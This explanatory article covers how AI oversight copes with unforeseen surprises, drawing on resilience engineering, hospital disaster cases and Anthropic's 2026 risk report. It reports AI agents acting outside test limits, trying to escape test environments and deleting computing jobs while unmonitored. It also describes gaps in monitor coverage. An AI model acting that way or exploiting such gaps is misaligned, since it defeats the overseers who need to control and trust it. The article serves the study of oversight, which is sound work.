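# How AI oversight can adapt to surprises it was not designed for

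## What is AI oversight, and what counts as a surprise to it?

AI oversight consists of the people, software and procedures that watch an AI system, judge what it does and can stop it. Developers need it because they now give AI models long tasks to carry out alone, and they cannot yet guarantee that a model will do only what its users intended. A model working in this way is called an agent, and it can run code, browse the web and direct other agents. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute counts both the ability to track what agents do while they are in use and the ability to understand afterwards what happened in an incident as oversight.

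### The parts of oversight

A monitor is software, often itself an AI model, that checks another AI system's actions, outputs or reasoning and raises alerts. Some monitors work in real time. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) describes one that watches for agents trying to escape a test environment. It blocks the action from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Other monitors work offline, checking records of finished work, so their alerts come after the action is over.

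Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave figures for its offline monitors in its *Risk Report* (2026), and a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), collects them. Coverage of the company's internal traffic was very uneven. One monitor, which reads only what the model writes, checked every extended-reasoning response from the common agent tools. A second, which also reads the instructions the model received, checked 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. (By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.)

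Human reviewers come next. At Anthropic, a further automated stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 agent runs a week to researchers, who read them. Reviewers make mistakes too. When monitors flagged faulty training environments (the simulated tasks on which models practise), some reviewers dismissed the flags as false alarms, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

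An urgent alert also needs somebody available to answer it at any hour, and software companies have long kept engineers on call for this. *On adaptive capacity in incident response* (Cook, Allspaw and Long, 2021) describes a company where each development team had its own on-call engineer, and a separate group of experienced staff took turns joining any incident that ran long or affected many customers. Even fast responders can start late. In April 2026, some contractors gained access to Anthropic models without permission. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but one of the models had been accessible for roughly two weeks.

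Outside evaluators check the developer's own account, and how much they can check depends on their terms of access. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's risk report in the autumn of 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), two weeks later, Anthropic supplied extensive non-public data and could redact it, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made. In this second review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's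 early warning threshold.

Somebody must also have the authority to halt the work. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development and deployment go ahead. They then share the decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. After AI agents acted outside the limits of their tests in July 2026, Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier kinds of training. The AI Security Institute reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused its highest-risk cyber tests after an incident, and that it resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October with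 real-time monitoring in place.

Software does most of the monitoring because there is too much for people to read. After the July incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, the written records of what its models had done, for signs of internet access. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute per transcript, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read those 9.2 million and about 4,000 years to read the full set. Agents also act too quickly for a person to approve each of their thousands of small actions before it runs.

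The drawback of this arrangement is that people mostly see what the software passes up to them. The search of 481 million transcripts was a second attempt, because an earlier, narrower search had missed a set of records containing another incident. In another case from the risk report, agents were running outside any monitor's coverage, and staff found out only because one of the agents deleted a large number of computing jobs.

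### Designed-for conditions

Every oversight system has designed-for conditions, meaning the threats, loads and circumstances that its designers planned for. For example, an imaginary monitor scores each agent's transcript from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to five known misbehaviours, such as deleting files without permission or switching off a log. The designers expect 100,000 transcripts a week. They set the alert threshold at 80 because about 50 transcripts a week score above that, and the reviewers have time to read 50. The design works as long as misbehaviour resembles one of the five, traffic stays near 100,000 transcripts a week, and the reviewers still have time to read 50.

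Suppose traffic triples, so that 150 transcripts a week pass the threshold. The reviewers either leave 100 of them unread or skim them all. The designers can use ordinary remedies, such as hiring more reviewers or raising the threshold and accepting that they will miss some milder cases. Now suppose an agent does something harmful that resembles none of the five misbehaviours, and its transcript scores 12. To catch it, the designers would have to lower the threshold to 12, which would send the reviewers thousands of harmless transcripts, far more than they could read. Moving the threshold trades missed cases against false alarms for behaviours already on the list, but it doesn't add new behaviours to the list.

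In the spring of 2026, Anthropic had the first kind of trouble, a serious overload that people could understand without any new ideas. The company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. Each flagged environment needed a human decision, and faults began to appear faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April, Anthropic froze all changes to these environments for roughly a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged over 10% of the environments in its production mix.

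### Situational and fundamental surprise

Wears and Webb (2011), in *Fundamental On Situational Surprise*, distinguish situational surprises from fundamental ones. A situational surprise may come at an unexpected time, but people can explain it, and it fits their existing ideas about how their system works and fails. A fundamental surprise is astonishing, often inexplicable, and forces them to abandon those ideas. The terms come from Zvi Lanir, who wrote about the Yom Kippur War of 1973, when a joint Egyptian and Syrian attack caught Israel unprepared.

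The Naval Postgraduate School's *Resilience Corner*, a column on military planning, illustrates the difference with a lottery. For someone who buys a ticket, losing is a normal event. Winning is a situational surprise, because it is rare but everybody knows it can happen. Winning without having bought a ticket is a fundamental surprise, because the winner has to ask what sort of lottery this is.

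Wears and Webb set out four differences that Lanir named between situational and fundamental surprise. First, a fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs, while a situational surprise is compatible with them. Second, nobody can specify beforehand what to be alert for in the fundamental case. Third, learning from a fundamental surprise is hard, whereas learning from a situational one seems easy. Fourth, a warning can avert a situational surprise, but a warning of a fundamental surprise, if anyone believes it, is itself the surprise. For example, a lottery ticket-holder who is told that her number will come up can plan how to spend the money. If a man with no ticket is told that he is about to win, he would have to rethink how lotteries work to believe it, and he will more likely ignore the message.

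One event can contain both kinds of surprise. Wears and Webb studied a large hospital whose computer systems crashed late one Monday evening and stayed down for 67 hours. Some network hardware had failed, and because the hospital had lived through a total computer failure 13 years before, the staff took this for a known hazard. About 36 hours in, they discovered that an abandoned project had, years earlier, changed the permissions on the files that started the system, so nobody in the IT department could restart it. The department had been wrong to believe that it understood its own machines. But the hardware explanation had come first and was easier to grasp, and the deeper lesson hardly spread beyond the IT staff.

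A lapse at Anthropic was similar. The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that from May 2025 until April 2026, the company's safeguards against biological misuse did not run on traffic from its roughly 50,000 human feedback contractors. A single setting had turned off both the blocking and the logging of whatever the safeguards would have flagged. Anthropic later reviewed the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A wrong setting is a situational surprise, and a familiar one to engineers. The missing log is more troubling, because people normally take an empty log as a sign that nothing has happened. Whether this was a fundamental surprise depends on what the staff had believed about their logs.

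Overseers cannot simply watch for fundamental surprises, which are events that nobody could conceive of beforehand. Wears and Webb start from four activities that make an organisation resilient: monitoring, anticipating, responding and learning. Monitoring requires some idea of what to look at, and anticipating requires some idea of what may come. Overseers have neither before a fundamental surprise, so they can only respond to it and learn from it.

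That argument is right about named targets, but it goes a little too far if it suggests that watching is useless. In Increment's interview *Dr. David D. Woods* (2021), David Woods recalls studies of people who handle sudden workload well, such as anaesthetists. They noticed early evidence that events did not fit their expectations and began to check new sources of information before they knew what was wrong. An overseer can do that without a list of things to watch for. This gives people more time to respond, but it does not tell them what is coming, and there is a strong tendency to dismiss early evidence. Woods, Dekker and colleagues mention an organisation that noticed a fire overseas and judged it irrelevant, until a fire of its own made the earlier one critically important.

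*Rethinking Resilience Analytics* (Eisenberg, Seager and Alderson, 2019) argues that even the most advanced artificial intelligence cannot respond to fundamental surprise. A data-driven model of the sort that helps to run power grids and flood defences can correct itself when observations depart from its predictions, but only if its structure can represent that kind of departure. If the structure rests on a mistaken picture, the people who built the model must change it. The paper's cautionary example is Google Flu Trends, which predicted influenza from search terms. It launched in 2008 and worked well at first, but then stopped working, and Google abandoned it as a stand-alone service in 2015. The paper's conclusion now looks too strong about noticing surprises, because a monitor that is a general language model can comment on behaviour that nobody listed. But people still choose which traffic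 the monitor reads and what follows from its alerts, and they base those choices on their own picture of the danger.

### Resilience engineering

Resilience engineering studies how organisations cope with such events. It began in the early 2000s in response to several accidents at NASA, including the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, for which Woods was an advising investigator. Woods founded the field with Erik Hollnagel, Nancy Leveson and others, and the three edited an early collection, *Resilience Engineering: Concepts and Precepts* (2006). Woods distinguishes robustness, the ability to withstand known risks, from the ability to extend what one can do when events go beyond the plan. The second ability depends on adaptive capacity, a potential to change how one works that exists before trouble starts. He calls events that require this capacity "model surprise", which is close to Lanir's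 fundamental surprise.

Researchers in this field look closely at how people keep risky work going. Emergency doctors, air traffic controllers and software engineers all face constant disruption, yet their systems keep running most of the time. Cook and colleagues describe a consortium that brought Ohio State University researchers into the offices of technology companies, including IBM, Salesforce and Etsy, to compare how engineers anticipated and handled incidents. Such studies produce detailed accounts of work under pressure, including improvisation that no manual contains. They provide weaker evidence of how often a practice would help elsewhere, because a case study may show only that it helped once, in one place.

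AI developers still reason largely from lists of threats. Anthropic's risk report resembles a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. On the danger of misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions, it covers eight pathways to catastrophe, such as sabotage of safety research, and one of its supporting claims is that "threat modeling is sufficient". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), objects that dealing with eight named dangers shows little about a ninth, unless the developer had made no special preparation for the eight. The objection is sound, for the same reason that a student's marks on questions seen in advance are a poor guide to the marks on new ones. Offensive hacking was not among the report's four threat models, yet a cyber incident was the main reason Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment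 risk from "very low" to "low". Hacking was a familiar danger, and the company could have given it a chapter. It could not have done so for a danger nobody had thought of, which leaves open what oversight can draw on when its list of threats is incomplete.

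## How does adaptive capacity differ from robustness?

Adaptive capacity is an organisation's ability to put its people, tools and time to new uses when it meets a threat it had not listed, whereas robustness is its ability to withstand the threats it already knows. An AI developer therefore can't prepare for surprises just by strengthening its defences against known dangers. Woods argues that this can backfire, because a system tuned very closely to known dangers may do worse when an unknown one arrives.

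### Four meanings of resilience

*Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (Woods, 2015) distinguishes four meanings of "resilience". Rebound is a return to normal after a disruption, as when engineers restart a crashed monitor. Robustness is the ability to withstand stresses that designers planned for, as when they build the monitor to cope with twice its usual traffic. Graceful extensibility is the ability to stretch capacity when a surprise pushes a system past its limits. For example, staff might discover that an agent is doing something the monitor can't recognise and set up a manual check that afternoon. Sustained adaptability is the ability to keep making such changes for years as the models and their dangers change.

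Alderson (2019), in *Outmaneuvering Complexity in Worlds of Surprise*, calls a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a set of perturbations. Anyone who uses the word therefore has to specify the property, the system, the perturbations, and how much change still counts as "the same". Suppose a monitor keeps its detection rate within 5% of normal when traffic doubles, but loses half of it when agents start to write in a language that was rare in its training data. Its detection rate is robust to the extra traffic but not to the new language, so a buyer learns very little from being told that the monitor is "robust" without being told which perturbations that covers.

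Surfing Complexity's *dealing with new kinds of trouble* (2021), a blog post about running software services, illustrates graceful extensibility with an on-call engineer who is alerted to a failure. The runbook lists steps for dealing with known failures, but none of them fit this one. The engineer has to work out what to do on the spot, perhaps redirecting traffic or replacing some machines, and the service recovers. The software could not handle the failure alone, but if the engineer counts as part of the system, the system handled it by changing itself. If the runbook had contained the right steps, the same recovery would have been a case of robustness, because somebody would have planned for it.

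The engineer could do this only because, before the failure, they already knew the machines and had permission to change them. *Resilience is a Verb* (Woods, 2018) explains that an organisation can have adaptive capacity without constantly changing its plans. It can follow one plan for months, as long as somebody keeps checking whether the plan still fits. Woods's positive example is space shuttle mission control, where staff trained for anomalies but expected the next one not to match any they had practised.

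A way of adapting can also stop working, which is why Woods treats sustained adaptability separately. Surfing Complexity's *Plus c'est la même chose, plus ça change* explains it as the ability to change how one changes. Suppose the on-call engineer always solves strange failures by phoning the one colleague who understands the database. This works until the colleague leaves. A company with sustained adaptability would notice this dependence before the colleague left and find another way.

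Wears and Webb start from Erik Hollnagel's four potentials for resilience: responding, monitoring, learning and anticipating. Hollnagel's definition of resilience, which *Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience* (2018) quotes, covers expected as well as unexpected conditions, so it includes much of what Woods would call robustness. Woods lists the same activities, except that he has synchronising instead of monitoring. Synchronising means keeping groups at different levels of an organisation in step with one another and with events.

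### Why optimised defences can be brittle

In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Jean Carlson and John Doyle propose a mechanism, also called "highly optimized tolerance", by which good design produces fragility. They imagine a forest on a grid, where empty squares act as firebreaks. A spark burns every tree connected to the one it hits, and sparks land more often in some places than in others. To save the most trees on average, the planner puts most firebreaks where sparks are common and leaves large unbroken stands where sparks are rare. Ordinary fires then do little damage. But if a single tree grows in a firebreak, fire can spread through it. And if sparks begin to land evenly across the forest, large fires become more common than small ones.

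The arithmetic is easier to follow with two threats instead of a forest. This example uses a model that Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, with the constants dropped. Threat A has a probability of 0.9 and threat B a probability of 0.1. The designers have 4 units of defence to divide between the threats, and a threat with r units of defence against it causes a loss of 1/r. With a units against A and b units against B, the expected loss is 0.9/a + 0.1/b.

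At the best split, a little more defence would reduce the expected loss equally against either threat. The rate of reduction is 0.9/a² for A and 0.1/b² for B. These rates are equal when a is three times b, so the designers should put 3 units against A and 1 against B. Their expected loss is then 0.9/3 + 0.1/1 = 0.40, compared with 0.9/2 + 0.1/2 = 0.50 for an even split.

Now suppose the probabilities swap after the designers have built their defences. The optimised design's expected loss becomes 0.1/3 + 0.9/1, or about 0.93, while the even split's remains 0.50.

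| Units against A and B | Expected loss if the forecast holds | Expected loss if the probabilities swap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A smaller error in the forecast can still make the even split the better design. The two designs do equally well when A's probability is 0.75, and the even split does better below that. A designer should therefore optimise only when very sure of the forecast, and otherwise hedge.

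However, hedging works only for threats on the list. If a third threat appears, neither design has any units against it. 1/r has no finite value when r is zero, but in practice the loss would be whatever the new threat could destroy. To defend against it, someone would have to move units from A or B in time, which depends on adaptive capacity.

Designers can still gain a lot of protection for a small loss of yield. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) replanned the forest for an engineer who gives extra weight to very large losses, which makes the largest stands smaller. In a simulated forest of 128 by 128 squares, the average yield fell only from 0.904 to 0.900 with one degree of risk aversion and to 0.888 with a stronger one, and fires that destroy the whole forest disappeared. They conjectured that a forest of this kind would also suffer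 less from gaps in the firebreaks and from changes in where sparks land, though they noted that risk aversion could reduce yield more in other models. This is a strong argument for some slack, but the engineer is still planning only for fire, and smaller stands would not protect the forest from drought.

Carlson and Doyle stressed that their forest is not a realistic model of any specific system. It shows that optimisation can produce this kind of fragility, but it doesn't measure how fragile a hospital or an AI company is. Alderson goes further and conjectures that no design can escape the trade-off between robustness and fragility. Nobody has proved this for organisations, and Newman and colleagues' figures suggest that a design can sometimes gain a lot from the trade-off while giving up little.

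### The theory of graceful extensibility

In 2018, Woods published his theory of graceful extensibility, which assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. From these two assumptions he derives ten general statements about "units of adaptive behaviour", which may be people, teams or organisations. He calls the statements proto-theorems and says they still need testing. *Graceful extensibility in asset management* (Moerman, Schraagen and colleagues, 2021) lists all ten in Woods's three groups.

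Three of the statements concern a single unit. Every unit has limits on what it can handle, and events will keep occurring beyond those limits. Every unit therefore needs some way to stretch when demands threaten to use up its normal range of responses.

Another three concern networks. No unit has enough range to manage alone, so units have to coordinate. Neighbours can enlarge or shrink the range a struggling unit has left. As each unit pursues its own goals, it puts pressure on the others, which then look for new compromises between their own goals.

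The last four describe constraints that apply everywhere. A unit needs one kind of capacity for ordinary work and another for work near its limits, and increasing one partly reduces the other. Every unit is local, so nobody in the network can see everything. Any single view hides some things, though people can make up for this by comparing several views. Finally, units usually misjudge their own capacity and that of others, so they have to keep correcting their estimates.

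In this theory, the quantity to manage is the risk of saturation. A unit's capacity for manoeuvre is the range of responses it still has for what comes next, and the unit is saturated when current demands have used up that range. Woods, in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), defines the risk of saturation by comparing a unit's remaining range with the range it will need for present and coming demands. When this risk is not controlled, the unit is brittle and its performance may collapse suddenly. In *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), Woods recommends the same approach for networks of people and AI agents, with every agent adapting before it gets close to saturation, and points to a demonstration in flight-deck automation.

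Oversight teams with the same record of past performance can differ in adaptive capacity. Suppose two teams each answered every alert on time this month, but on their busiest days one had four reviewers to spare and the other had none. The second team is much closer to failure.

### Saturation in numbers

In an invented example, reviewers at an AI company can clear 60 alerts an hour. One morning, alerts begin to arrive at 90 an hour, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour. The company can call on trained staff from other teams, who clear another 40 an hour. With their help, it clears 100 an hour and the backlog shrinks by 10 an hour.

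If the reserve arrives 1 hour after the surge begins, 30 alerts are waiting, and the enlarged team needs 3 hours to clear the backlog, so the company is back to normal after 4 hours. If the reserve arrives after 3 hours, 90 alerts are waiting, and the team needs 9 hours, so the company is back to normal after 12. The 2-hour delay therefore postpones recovery by 8 hours. It also makes alerts wait longer. If the reviewers take alerts in order, one that comes in just as the reserve starts work waits 18 minutes in the first case and 54 minutes in the second, which is long enough for an agent to delete many files.

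Even with the reserve at work, the company has room for only 10 more alerts an hour. If arrivals rose from 90 to 105 an hour, the backlog would grow again and the company would be saturated, with nobody left to call. Calling the reserve late leaves the company with this little spare capacity for three times as long as calling it early.

Calling for help early is hard because the 30 alerts waiting after one hour might be a brief spike. Fire commanders face the same problem. In workshop slides, Woods (2019) draws on critical incidents in urban firefighting and concludes that a commander who waits until the need is definite asks too late. Commanders therefore keep some crews back as a tactical reserve and try to avoid having every crew busy at once. The drawback is that some crews stand by at fires that turn out not to need them.

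### Three ways adaptation breaks down

Woods describes three patterns of failure in systems that have to adapt. One is decompensation, in which trouble grows and spreads faster than people can decide on a response and carry it out. The company with the late reserve was heading toward decompensation, and it recovered only because arrivals stayed at 90 an hour. If arrivals had kept climbing, each new group of helpers would have faced a larger backlog than the last. Skill at anticipating trouble reduces this risk because it lets people start responding earlier.

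Working at cross-purposes is a failure of coordination in which each group does its own job well, but in ways that make things harder for other groups or for the whole organisation. Two fire crews can endanger each other by directing their hoses from opposite sides, and one crew can cut off an escape route that another is counting on. The equivalent in AI oversight might be a team that lowers its monitor's alert threshold to miss fewer cases, but sends reviewers more alerts than they can handle. Both teams could still report that they had met their targets. Adding people to either team would not solve this, because the problem is how the two teams' work fits together.

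Groups can also get stuck in outdated approaches, continuing with a method after evidence has built up that it no longer works. Woods's example is the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*. People at NASA, under pressure to meet production goals, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. The remedy is to learn from small surprises before a large one happens, which is difficult for a busy organisation with a good record.

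Moerman and colleagues studied a Dutch and Belgian railway project that had all three troubles. Its high-speed train, the Fyra V250, began running between Amsterdam and Brussels on 9 December 2012, after years of delay. The operators withdrew every train 39 days later, on 17 January 2013, after ice had caused one to lose a base plate and others kept breaking down. There was no fallback, and the existing service on the route had been cancelled when the new one started.

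Once the trains were in service, problems mounted faster than the railway could find and agree on solutions, a pattern called decompensation. The groups were also working at cross-purposes. The manufacturer mainly wanted to deliver trains, while the operators wanted help with faults, and the manufacturer did not share everything it knew about defects. Staff covered up design failures with workarounds but managed the workarounds badly, and the same failures returned. As the pressure grew and staff most needed alternatives, they put less effort into looking for them.

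### Is adaptation just a broader kind of robustness?

A sceptic could object that the reserve of reviewers is itself part of a design, because somebody foresaw busy mornings, trained the staff and set up a way to call them. On this view, adaptive capacity is robustness to a broader set of disturbances, so the two differ only in degree. Alderson's own terms partly support the objection, since the kinds of robustness he lists include evolvability, which covers possibly large changes over long periods. Carlson and Doyle also note that engineers commonly accept less than the best average performance to leave room for flaws, which is a decision made in advance.

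Woods agrees that preparation has to come first, writing in his 2019 slides that responding to surprise requires "preparatory investments". He answers the objection by distinguishing base from extended adaptive capacity. Base capacity applies far from saturation, where an organisation improves by getting the same results from fewer resources, while extended capacity applies near saturation, where it improves by getting more out of the resources it has. Spending on one takes resources from the other, so a manager who removes idle reviewers makes ordinary days more efficient but loses the people who would have helped on a bad one.

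In the two-threat example, suppose the designers keep one of their four units unassigned and divide the other three in the best ratio, with 2.25 for A and 0.75 for B. While the spare unit stays idle, the expected loss from A and B rises from 0.40 to 0.53. Until something new happens, the spare unit looks like waste, and somebody will probably propose getting rid of it.

This trade-off is real, but it doesn't fully answer the sceptic, because defence against A and defence against B also compete for the same four units, and nobody would say that they differ in kind. Woods makes a better argument elsewhere, that events at a system's limits are "model surprise" and not simply improbable. A designer who knows the possible events but is unsure how likely they are can hedge, as the even split does, but hedging doesn't help if the designer's picture of the events is wrong. Alderson's definition of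 robustness requires a stated set of perturbations, and nobody can state the set of fundamental surprises. Calling a successful response to one of them "robustness" therefore drops the requirement that made the term useful.

The field evidence for Woods's distinction is thin. Moerman and colleagues broke the ten proto-theorems into 24 smaller patterns and looked for them in material about the Fyra, including reports, videos and internal memos. They found 21. The three missing patterns were capacity for manoeuvre, the idea that risk depends on how much of that capacity remains, and the split between base and extended capacity. These are the parts that set the theory apart from ordinary risk management. One of the 21 matches is also doubtful, because they counted a pattern about saturation as present even though they noted that what they had seen was traditional risk management.

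Moerman and colleagues suggest that capacity for manoeuvre went unrecognised because nobody can yet measure it. Woods might add that the project failed partly because nobody was keeping track of this capacity. That may well be right, but one failure cannot establish it, particularly when the researchers chose the case as an example of failed adaptation, had one person do all the coding, and tested no rival theory. The study shows that Woods's vocabulary can describe a failure after the fact, but not that organisations with more extended capacity do better.

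People design both robustness and adaptive capacity, and many real cases fall in between. A reserve that can only clear familiar alerts on busy mornings makes a company robust to busy mornings. The useful difference is when somebody decides what a resource is for, which is in advance for robustness and after a surprise appears for adaptive capacity. Suppose a monitor scores transcripts for five known misbehaviours, and its owners hire two more reviewers. If the new reviewers may read only the transcripts that the monitor flags, the company is better protected against those five misbehaviours. If they may also investigate an odd transcript that scored too low to be flagged, the company gains some adaptive capacity as well, but the queue of flagged transcripts will grow while they do so.

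## What do hospitals draw on when patients or failures exceed the plan?

When patients or failures exceed a hospital's plan, staff mostly find new uses for what they already have. A lobby becomes a treatment area, a surgeon takes over work that emergency doctors normally lead, and a command system rehearsed for hurricanes is used to manage a computer crash. Hospitals are good places to study adaptive capacity because they run close to their limits on ordinary days and cannot close while staff work out what to do. Researchers have also reconstructed some of their worst nights almost hour by hour.

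### The Formosa Fun Coast explosion

At 20:32 on 27 June 2015, cornstarch powder exploded at a water-park party in New Taipei City, Taiwan. The explosion injured 499 people, 15 of whom died. The average age of the injured was 23. Many wore swimwear that burned easily, and the burns covered 44% of the body on average. Within six hours, the injured had reached 36 hospitals. About 60% of patients came by ambulance, and the rest made their own way.

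For *Rethinking preparedness planning in disaster emergency care* (2021), Chuang, Woods and colleagues approached hospitals that had received many burn patients for their size, and four agreed to take part. Starting a year and a half after the explosion, the researchers used admission logs to work out how the number of patients in each emergency department rose and fell, and interviewed 34 staff at several levels.

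| Hospital | Burn patients received | Emergency patients before they arrived | Peak number of emergency patients | Average net rise per 15 minutes | Hours above normal capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mackay Memorial | 60 | 43 | 88 | 5 | 5 |
| Taipei | 30 | 17 | 35 | 3 | 3 |
| Wan Fang | 15 | 26 | 37 | 2.75 | 1.5 |
| Shuang Ho | 13 | 27 | 35 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Hospital plans generally suit accidents on the scale of a bus crash, and Taipei Hospital had never dealt with more than 15 casualties at once. The plans provided an alarm to summon staff and a special numbering system for registering casualties. Hospitals also expected an emergency operations centre to tell them who was coming. Wan Fang did get a warning, but it was wrong. Staff prepared the lobby for a busload of people with mild burns, but fewer patients came, they arrived by ambulance, and some were severely burned.

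Mackay Memorial, a 20-minute drive from the park, had no clear news when its first burn patients arrived at 21:07. Its emergency department had 32 beds and was already over capacity. Staff sounded the alarm only after they treated two severe cases. They put breathing tubes into 20 patients that night, and an emergency doctor had to pull colleagues away from other tasks to help. People with milder burns got a rinse and wet gauze in the triage area, or washed their own burns in shower rooms and meeting rooms. Off-duty staff and outsiders crowded in. The department became orderly only after about 50 minutes, when a manager from the hospital's network arrived, rearranged the patients, had the waiting-room chairs removed and restricted entry.

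Taipei Hospital was smaller and had no burn beds, and its one senior plastic surgeon was away. But its vice-president saw an early news report while off site, guessed what was coming, and called the emergency and surgical managers before the operations centre did. The director of surgery took charge of the burn patients, and nurses learned burn care on the spot. One nurse went back to her own intensive care unit to fetch more ointment.

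Several of these people acted before anyone asked them to, and not all of them were senior. At Mackay Memorial, a young doctor from outside the emergency department realised that burn ointment would run out and asked suppliers for an urgent delivery. Staff also set aside ordinary rules, bypassing stock procedures, including those for controlled drugs, and handing patients over to other hospitals by word of mouth, with limited paperwork to follow. Senior managers rang the operations centre and asked it to stop sending patients.

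Many of these changes moved a shortage from one place to another. Mackay Memorial treated breathing problems first and left most burn dressings to the wards, so its emergency department ran short of space and breathing equipment, and the hospital needed burn ointment later. Taipei dressed burns in the emergency department and nearly ran out of ointment there. All four hospitals kept incomplete records, and some patients ended up with two identities or none. The Taiwanese Ministry of Health and Welfare's *Explanation of how the EMS system for mass casualty incidents* (2015) describes a national system in which each hospital enters the casualties it is treating. Busy staff put off these entries, so the list was incomplete during the emergency. People responding to an AI incident could face the same choice between spending time on a shared record and spending it on stopping an agent.

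Chuang and colleagues sorted what staff had done into 18 kinds of adaptation, and added a nineteenth from published accounts of two other hospitals. Most came from individual initiative and changes to ordinary protocols, and few from a practised disaster plan. They conclude that plans and guidelines alone did not make the hospitals ready. They propose that planners write new scenarios based on the four hospitals' patterns of overload, including longer ones, and check their existing plans against the 19 adaptations. They say this is only a beginning and nobody has yet tried it in a real crisis.

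The conclusion is reasonable, but the plans were still useful. Shuang Ho, which had the most emergency space and the slowest arrivals, could follow some of its standard procedures and was soon back to normal. The alarm also came from the plan, and staff at the other hospitals used the plan as a starting point for handling things it didn't cover. The low death rate doesn't show that improvisation saved lives, because it covers 36 hospitals and all the burn treatment after the first night, and the study had no comparison group of hospitals that improvised less. A hospital that adds all 19 adaptations to its plan will be more robust to mass burns, but a different disaster may require an adaptation that isn't among them.

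### A hospital without its computers

In the 67-hour computer failure that *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* describes, patients arrived at a normal or even low rate, but the hospital had lost much of its ability to deal with them. The IT staff replaced the broken network hardware, but a second, independent hardware fault held up the restart. Only after fixing that did they find that the abandoned project had locked them out of the start-up files. (The project's purpose had been to make the system more reliable.)

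Doctors waited four to six hours to order tests and scans and get the results. The hospital cancelled all its planned procedures on Wednesday and Thursday, including 52 major ones, and sent at least 70 ambulance cases elsewhere. The direct cost was close to $4 million, excluding lost income. As far as anyone knows, no patient was harmed.

The hospital first tried the familiar ways of freeing capacity, which were postponing operations and sending recovering patients home sooner. Neither worked as well as managers would have hoped. Tuesday's operations were well under way before anyone understood how serious the failure was, and doctors were reluctant to discharge patients whose test results had not come back. The computer failure had created the need for spare beds and blocked one of the main ways of getting them. Any reserve that depends on the system it backs up carries this risk. For example,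 an AI company that plans to review transcripts by hand when its monitor fails can't do so if the same failure stops the transcripts from being saved.

Other responses were new. The area has frequent hurricanes, so the hospital had a well-rehearsed command team, which it adapted to run the response. The team made decisions for the whole hospital, such as cancelling operations, while each department found its own ways to keep working. Finance staff could not produce bills, so they carried orders, materials and results around the building instead.

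Without the computers, staff could not issue the usual record numbers, and they needed two attempts to find another way to track patients. The emergency department first used a quick registration method that it had nearly finished preparing. But different departments used the same field for different information, and several patients got "lost" in the system. The method failed because nobody had tried it across departments, which is a common risk with improvised tools. Staff then turned to the numbers and pre-printed armbands that the hospital kept for mass casualties. People had imagined using these in a disaster with too many patients, but the designers had written the procedure for any mismatch between demand and resources, so it also worked on a quiet night with too few resources.

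After the failure, every major unit of the hospital held its own review, and the command team combined the reviews into 104 lessons. There was little blame. These lessons were local and technical. There was also a deeper lesson, and it was mainly the IT staff who acted on it: they did not fully understand their own system. They tightened their rules on changes by outside contractors and decided to expect more surprises.

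Wears and Webb give several reasons why a broken component became the accepted explanation, besides the fact that this explanation came first and was simple. Patients needed care at every hour, so people concentrated on what they could fix at once. The success of the improvised response also made a deeper inquiry seem less important. Finally, the hospital's parent organisation had already committed to a new records system from another supplier, which gave the misleading impression that the old system's faults would soon stop mattering. Nobody hid anything, and the IT leaders explained their findings as they made them.

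Wears and Webb question whether anyone outside IT needed the deeper lesson, since clinical staff must prepare for the effects of computer failures but can do little to prevent them. That doubt seems right for a ward nurse, but it is less convincing for the senior leaders, who had a new system on the way and were in a position to ask what the contractors installing it might leave behind.

A six-day failure at a 700-bed Australian hospital in May 2017 had a similarly hidden cause. After a ransomware attack disrupted hospitals in Britain, the Australian hospital's IT staff installed protective patches, and according to one employee, one of these treated staff logins as a threat. For *Management of a critical downtime event involving integrated electronic health record*, Dave, Boorman and Walker (2020) interviewed nine people involved in the response. Planning had a larger role here, since the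 hospital already had written downtime procedures and scheduled four shutdowns a year. Staff moved inpatient records to paper, and when the system returned, doctors, pharmacists and nurses checked the medication records together as they copied them back. The interviewees were positive about the experience, though four of them belonged to the team that had managed it.

### Losing control on an ordinary evening

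An explosion or a computer failure at least makes it obvious that something is wrong. "Free fall", a paper by Wears, Perry and McFauls, describes a harder case, which Nemeth, Wears and colleagues retell in *Minding the Gaps*. At 15:00, an American emergency department was holding 43 patients whom the hospital had admitted but had no beds for. Of these, 28 were in a special unit and 15 were in the treatment areas and the hallway. Patients on ventilators filled all four critical care bays. During the change of shift, an ambulance brought in another critically ill patient, and five more arrived over the next four hours.

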